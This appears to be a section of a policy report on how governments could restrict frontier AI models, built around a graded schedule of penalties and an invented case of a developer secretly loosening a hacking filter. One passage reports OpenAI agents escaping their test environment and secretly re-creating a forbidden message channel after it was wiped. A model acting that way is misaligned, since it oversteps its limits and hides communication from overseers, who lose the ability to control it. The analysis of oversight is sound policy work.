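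Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that it was. Even if the output is speech, courts can distinguish between what a program expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that broke DVD copy protection. A filter that stops a model from breaking into computers resembles that ban. A cap on volume is also fairly safe legally because it applies regardless of content. A limit on what a model may say about politics would very probably be unconstitutional.

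### Should legislators create an express power?

The best argument for giving governments an express power to restrict models is that they restrict them anyway. Without a suitable law, American officials used export and procurement powers, with little warning to Anthropic and little explanation to the public. A statute could require a hearing and evidence of a defined breach, and let a court check whether a narrower restriction would have worked. Revocation would need at least as much legal justification.

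Opponents can reply that a milder power is easier to abuse. An official who decides which customers may use a model, or which answers it may give, can punish a disfavoured company while appearing moderate. A company may also accept an unlawful restriction because it would expire before a lawsuit ended. The California judge's finding that Anthropic probably faced retaliation shows that there is a real risk of officials punishing companies in this area.

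That danger already exists under present laws, and vague powers make it worse. It is a good reason to define breaches narrowly and guarantee fast court review, but a weaker reason to let officials improvise.

### Powers available in December 2026

| Power | Who holds it | What it can limit | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93: reduce a systemic risk | European Commission | Capabilities and perhaps uses | None |
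| AI Act, Article 93: restrict, withdraw or recall | European Commission | Users and volume, perhaps uses, or the whole model | None; a spokesman mentioned it publicly in September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 101: fines | European Commission | Nothing directly, but fines enforce Article 93 measures | None |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Nothing; fines only | In force since January 2026 |
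| RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Nothing; fines only | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| June 2 executive order | Federal agencies, with the developer's consent | Users and timing of release | No binding use possible; OpenAI agreed to a staged release of GPT-5.6 |
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Users, by nationality or location | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
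| Consumer-protection orders | Federal Trade Commission | Uses and perhaps capabilities | Rite Aid, 2023; Rytr, 2024, later set aside |
| Supply-chain designation | US Department of Defense | Use by defence contractors | Anthropic, 2026; one of two designations blocked in March |

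## How could a schedule of restrictions for AI developers be designed?

None of the AI laws in force sets out a full scale of restrictions, so a legislature would have to design one. The most important choice is to use separate orders for protection and punishment. A protective order would end as soon as the model passed a safety test, while a penalty would last for a minimum time so that the developer couldn't end it early with a quick repair.

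The closest thing to a published schedule is the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released in June. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It lists four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published its required reports or evaluations.
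- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

A government agency could respond to a violation with fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects it and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. OpenAI's proposal from the same month relies on an evaluator that cannot block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

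Anthropic presents its remedies as options, and it has an interest in rules that would bind both itself and its competitors. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside the company have responded unenthusiastically to its chief executive's proposals. The table fills gaps in Anthropic's framework with inferences from other industries and from the June 2026 order against the company.

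| Design choice | Possible rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missed test or report, a false statement, or an unreported weakening of a safeguard | Anthropic for most of these; the last is an inference |
| Type of limit | Match it to the fault | Inference from the Waymo, Boeing and Wells Fargo cases |
| Proof | The regulator proves the breach and the developer proves the repair | Inference; California's driverless-car rules are similar |
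| Notice | Ten working days to respond before a penalty | EU procedure |
| Emergency | Immediate order, which lapses unless a court upholds it | Anthropic |
| Length of a penalty | At least three months, a review every three months, and expiry after a year unless the regulator proves a continuing breach | Inference |
| Lifting | A test with a pass mark that the order states | Inference |
| Skipping steps | Triggers fixed in advance | O'Brien and colleagues |
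| Monitoring | Evaluators assigned by the regulator | Anthropic, for high-stakes cases |
| Dependent users | Exemption lists and backup plans | O'Brien and colleagues |

### Triggers and types of limit

Anthropic's list of four violations that can lead to a restriction omits some of the conduct that a regulator most needs to deter. A developer that failed to report an incident would face fines but not a restriction. The framework also defines an incident narrowly, mainly as stolen or sabotaged model weights, actual harm, or a model that escapes control or deceives its developer. A developer that quietly weakened a safeguard might therefore have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. It would have to publish a new safety document when it deployed a model with weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one, but it is unclear whether this covers a change to a model already deployed. The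 law should require developers to report any material weakening of a safeguard, perhaps within the 15 days that Anthropic suggests for incidents.

Most of the other triggers could be based on duties developers already have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that US state bills and international rules repeatedly require developers to write a safety framework, publish it and assess their models' risks.

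A single late report should normally lead only to a repair order. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since no governance system can prevent every risk. That reasoning does not apply to deliberate concealment, because the developer chose it.

The restriction should address what went wrong. If a model can do something dangerous, the regulator should limit that capability, much as California kept Waymo off freeways but let it drive on ordinary streets. If a developer is gaining customers faster than it can monitor them, a cap on growth makes more sense. If a developer does not know who its customers are, the regulator could let it serve only verified users until it has identified the rest.

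### Proof, notice and the end of a restriction

The regulator should have to prove a breach because it is making the accusation. The developer should then have to prove that it has fixed the problem, since it controls the model and the records. In an emergency, the regulator could act on weaker evidence, provided that the order lapses after a set period unless a court approves it. Anthropic suggests that the regulator should be able to act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the regulator could do nothing about a new danger until an evaluator or the developer had confirmed it. A separate emergency power would let the regulator act before then.

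Making penalties expire after a year would prevent them from dragging on like the Wells Fargo asset cap, which lasted more than seven years. A protective order should not expire automatically, because the developer could wait it out without fixing anything. Instead, the regulator should publish the model's test results at every review.

The developer also has to be able to meet the conditions for lifting a restriction. In June 2026 the Trump administration said that Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the bypass. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that this was impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code is also good at finding flaws, and no filter can separate the two precisely enough. The government nevertheless lifted its order after Anthropic built a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government evidently accepted an imperfect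 fix, and Anthropic would have known from the start that this was enough if the government had stated a pass mark.

Demanding full compliance with every duty would be a mistake too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that delaying a company's work until it complies in every area would be costly and inflexible. But a company eager to proceed may fix the original fault inadequately. A reasonable compromise is to test that fix thoroughly and address unrelated shortcomings in separate orders.

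### When to skip steps

Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that somebody must have clear authority to stop an AI system. Developers' own promises are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for promising to pause development "when necessary" and to withdraw a model as a last resort without specifying what would trigger either step.

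O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a more precise trigger. If there is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has solved the problem. Automatic triggers suit failures that spread too fast for people to react, but staff also need the power to act when something dangerous happens that no trigger covers.

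*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes letting regulators deny market access for especially serious breaches. Its example is a company that ignores the regulator's explicit instructions and repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is sensible for punishing defiance, but a regulator could not wait for a second release if the first might help someone start a pandemic.

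### Monitoring and dependent users

The developer should not choose its own inspectors. Anthropic proposes that an agency rate evaluators on their rigour and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, perhaps paid from a common industry fund. The regulator would still need its own powers to demand information and inspect sites. It also needs a protected channel for employees to report concerns, since Aegerion's employees exposed its conduct when the official assessments did not.

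Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a power to stop a system "is a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested that power. A regulator could therefore hold drills. For an hour, the developer would send hacking-related requests from a small share of its users to a weaker model, and inspectors would check that verified users kept their access. A drill might have caught the kind of software fault that locked patients out of the clozapine programme.

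O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers protect hospitals and energy firms by writing backup plans into their contracts. A customer might switch to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They caution that in some fields it may be safer not to depend on the model at all. The regulator should approve the exemption list before any breach occurs and limit each exemption to a stated use, because otherwise every large customer would claim to be essential once the order came. Security teams would need verified access.

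### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Alder earns $20 billion a year from a frontier model. Alder promises in its safety framework that a classifier will block at least 98% of forbidden hacking requests, and the classifier blocks about 99%. Programmers complain about false alarms, so in March Alder loosens the classifier. Alder is legally required to report the change within 15 days but doesn't. By June, when a former employee tells the regulator, the change has earned Alder an extra $150 million in profit.

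#### Repair order

Inspectors open ordinary accounts and send 300 forbidden requests. Sixty get through, compared with a promised maximum of about six. This result and the missing report justify a repair order, which requires Alder to switch the old filter back on within 72 hours, preserve its records and disclose every other safeguard it has changed in the past year. Restoring the old filter is probably the fastest way to protect the public because it still exists. The only drawback for legitimate customers is more false alarms.

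To close the order, Alder must pass a test of 1,000 new requests with no more than 12 getting through. Passing would make inspectors about 95% confident that the filter lets through less than 2% of such requests. A filter that lets 1% through would pass only about four times in five, so Alder should get a second attempt, but not unlimited attempts, because a bad filter would eventually pass by luck. The test would also include harmless requests.

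If an engineer had overlooked the reporting rule, the case could end at this step with a modest fine. A missed deadline or evidence of deliberate concealment would justify the next step.

#### Freeze on new customers

Internal messages show that a vice-president knew about the duty to report and told staff to wait until after a product launch. The regulator gives Alder ten working days to respond, holds a hearing and then bars it from taking on new customers for three months from July.

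Each month's new customers normally add $50 million to Alder's monthly profit, so the freeze costs Alder $50 million in the first month, $100 million in the second and $150 million in the third. The total is $300 million, not counting customers Alder never wins back. If the regulator catches half of such breaches, the expected penalty is $150 million, which equals what Alder gained from the breach. To make the breach unprofitable, the regulator would need to add a fine or a fourth month of the freeze (another $200 million).

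Passing the filter test does not end the freeze, because Alder's offence was concealment. Evaluators also pick 60 safety-related changes at random from Alder's software records and check whether it reported each one. If it reported all 60, they can be about 95% confident that it reported at least 95% of such changes, and the freeze ends after its third month. Another hidden change would extend the freeze, and a new failure of the filter would justify limiting the capability itself.

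#### No hacking capability for unverified users

In August, inspectors discover that the filter is off again for people who reach the model through a reseller, and Alder cannot explain why. The regulator now has evidence that Alder cannot keep the repair in place. It orders Alder to send all hacking-related requests from unverified users to a weaker model, however those users get access. Verified security teams keep the full capability. Before the regulator gives this order, inspectors must show that the weaker model is much less useful to attackers. Otherwise the order would inconvenience customers without hindering attackers.

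Alder can regain the capability by passing the filter test on every route twice, a month apart. A small share of users get it back first, then everyone. Waymo's return to freeways suggests why this caution is worthwhile, because the repair seemed adequate until the cars encountered new roadworks. If Alder evades the limit, or if attackers can reliably get past it and do serious harm, the regulator can seek withdrawal.

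#### Withdrawal

In October, an evaluator inside Alder finds that the company has been giving some large customers an unfiltered copy of the model and deleting the logs. No narrower limit can work if the company destroys the evidence needed to check compliance, so the regulator asks a court to order the model off the market. Hospitals on the exemption list move to the backup systems in their contracts.

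Alder could return only after an independent review, a condition that O'Brien and colleagues include among their shutdown tools. Alder would have to show that different people now controlled the filter and the logs, and that evaluators could see both without asking permission. A better filter score would not be enough. Alder might then serve only verified users at first, and regain the rest of its market in stages.

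If the tip in June had included evidence that attackers were using the model against hospitals, the regulator should have changed the order of the steps, limiting the capability the same day and leaving the freeze for a later hearing.

### Where the schedule would struggle

#### The fault is in the company

Alder's worst offence was dishonesty, which no filter can correct. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that rules should apply to the company rather than to a particular model, partly because developers already update their models almost weekly. On this view, the freeze should cover all of Alder's frontier models. New customers would have to wait even for models that had nothing wrong with them, but existing customers would lose nothing.

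The regulator could avoid even that delay by penalising the vice-president. Anderljung and colleagues note that US securities law lets regulators bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies. A similar ban for AI executives would punish whoever hid the change and leave customers unaffected.

#### The dangerous use is internal

A limit on customers would not have affected the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The agents had been exchanging messages through a service they were not meant to use. After OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the messages, the agents set up a new message board within days of the tests restarting.

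The schedule would need separate steps for internal use, such as cutting a model's network access, confining it to certain teams and stopping particular experiments. In its framework, Anthropic includes internal use in risk reports but doesn't say whether the ban on deploying further models would cover use by the developer's own staff. Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing development as well as deployment, and compare this to the US requirement that experimental aircraft get a special certificate before test flights. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI activities because it is burdensome.

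#### Other models can do the same thing

Removing the capability from Alder's model will protect few people if anyone can download an open-weight model that hacks equally well. The regulator should check whether such a model exists before it imposes the third step. The freeze, however, costs Alder more if customers can easily switch to a competitor, so strong competition makes restrictions better deterrents even though it reduces the protection they provide.

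Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standards, which suits protective orders but not penalties.

#### A newer model replaces the restricted one

If Alder released a successor in August, an order that named only the old model would soon apply to a product few people wanted. The freeze should therefore cover new accounts for any of Alder's frontier models. To keep Alder from avoiding the protective order by renaming an unsafe model, the order should cover every Alder model that can perform the same hacking tasks, except new models that pass the filter test before release.

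### Other responses to the same breach

| Response | Effect on the weakened filter | Main cost to customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of revenue | None without a repair order | Possibly higher prices | Leaves the danger in place |
| Outside monitors | Earlier discovery | Possible loss of privacy | No power to stop anything unless the law grants it |
| Liability | None until victims sue | Possibly higher prices | Slow, and victims may not know which model attackers used |
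| Bar on the next model | Pressure to repair it | A delayed upgrade | Leaves the current model unrestricted |

#### Fines

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a company of Alder's size is 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million. A fine that large would make the breach unprofitable if the regulator imposed it after more than a quarter of such breaches, whereas a three-month freeze would have to follow more than half. Anthropic proposes that fines rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. For Alder's first offence, a large fine and a repair order would probably work better than a freeze, without affecting new customers. The freeze becomes more useful where the law caps fines at $1 million per violation, as California's does, or if Alder breaks the rule again after paying a fine.

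#### Outside monitors

An evaluator with access to Alder's filter settings might have noticed the change in March. Finding such changes earlier limits the harm and makes every other penalty more effective. If monitors raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to offset Alder's $150 million gain would fall from $300 million to about $167 million.

Support for embedding monitors in AI companies is growing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. But Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Monitors would therefore work best with a regulator ready to act on what they find. They would also work best as a standing requirement, because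 monitors who arrived only after a breach could help prevent the next one but would have missed the first.

#### Liability

Nobody could sue Alder for damages if the weaker filter had not yet caused harm. If attackers used the model to break into a hospital, the hospital would have to find out which model they used and show that the old filter would have stopped them. Ball notes that most such cases end in dismissal or settlement, and only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. He compares suing a developer over its customers' misuse to suing a telephone company over a fraudulent call. The comparison is weaker here because Alder knowingly removed a protection it had promised.

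Ball's alternative would let private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers that meet a high safety standard. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse, but would lose that protection if they acted recklessly or deceitfully. A certifier could also withdraw the protection if a developer broke the standard. Alder could then be sued while its model stayed on sale, a middle step that wouldn't restrict anyone's access. How much this deterred Alder would depend on how likely victims were to sue and win.

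#### A bar on the next model

Except in extreme cases, Anthropic's framework would first bar a developer from deploying new models and restrict its existing ones only after that. This spares current customers and could deter a company that is racing its competitors. A three-month bar could cost the developer a lot if it planned to launch next week, but almost nothing if its next model were a year away. The bar might also delay a model with better safeguards, so the regulator should exempt a successor that corrects the fault.

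Alder could still train the new model and use it internally during a ban on deployment. A ban on training would prevent that, but is much harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international regime that would restrict large training runs and gather AI chips into monitored data centres, while letting people continue to use existing models. The regime is meant to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI development generally, not to punish one company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests chips that could not perform a very large training run without a digital licence. The licence could expire after a set period, so a regulator could stop a developer by not renewing it. Without such controls, the regulator would depend on evaluators inside Alder to tell it whether training had stopped.
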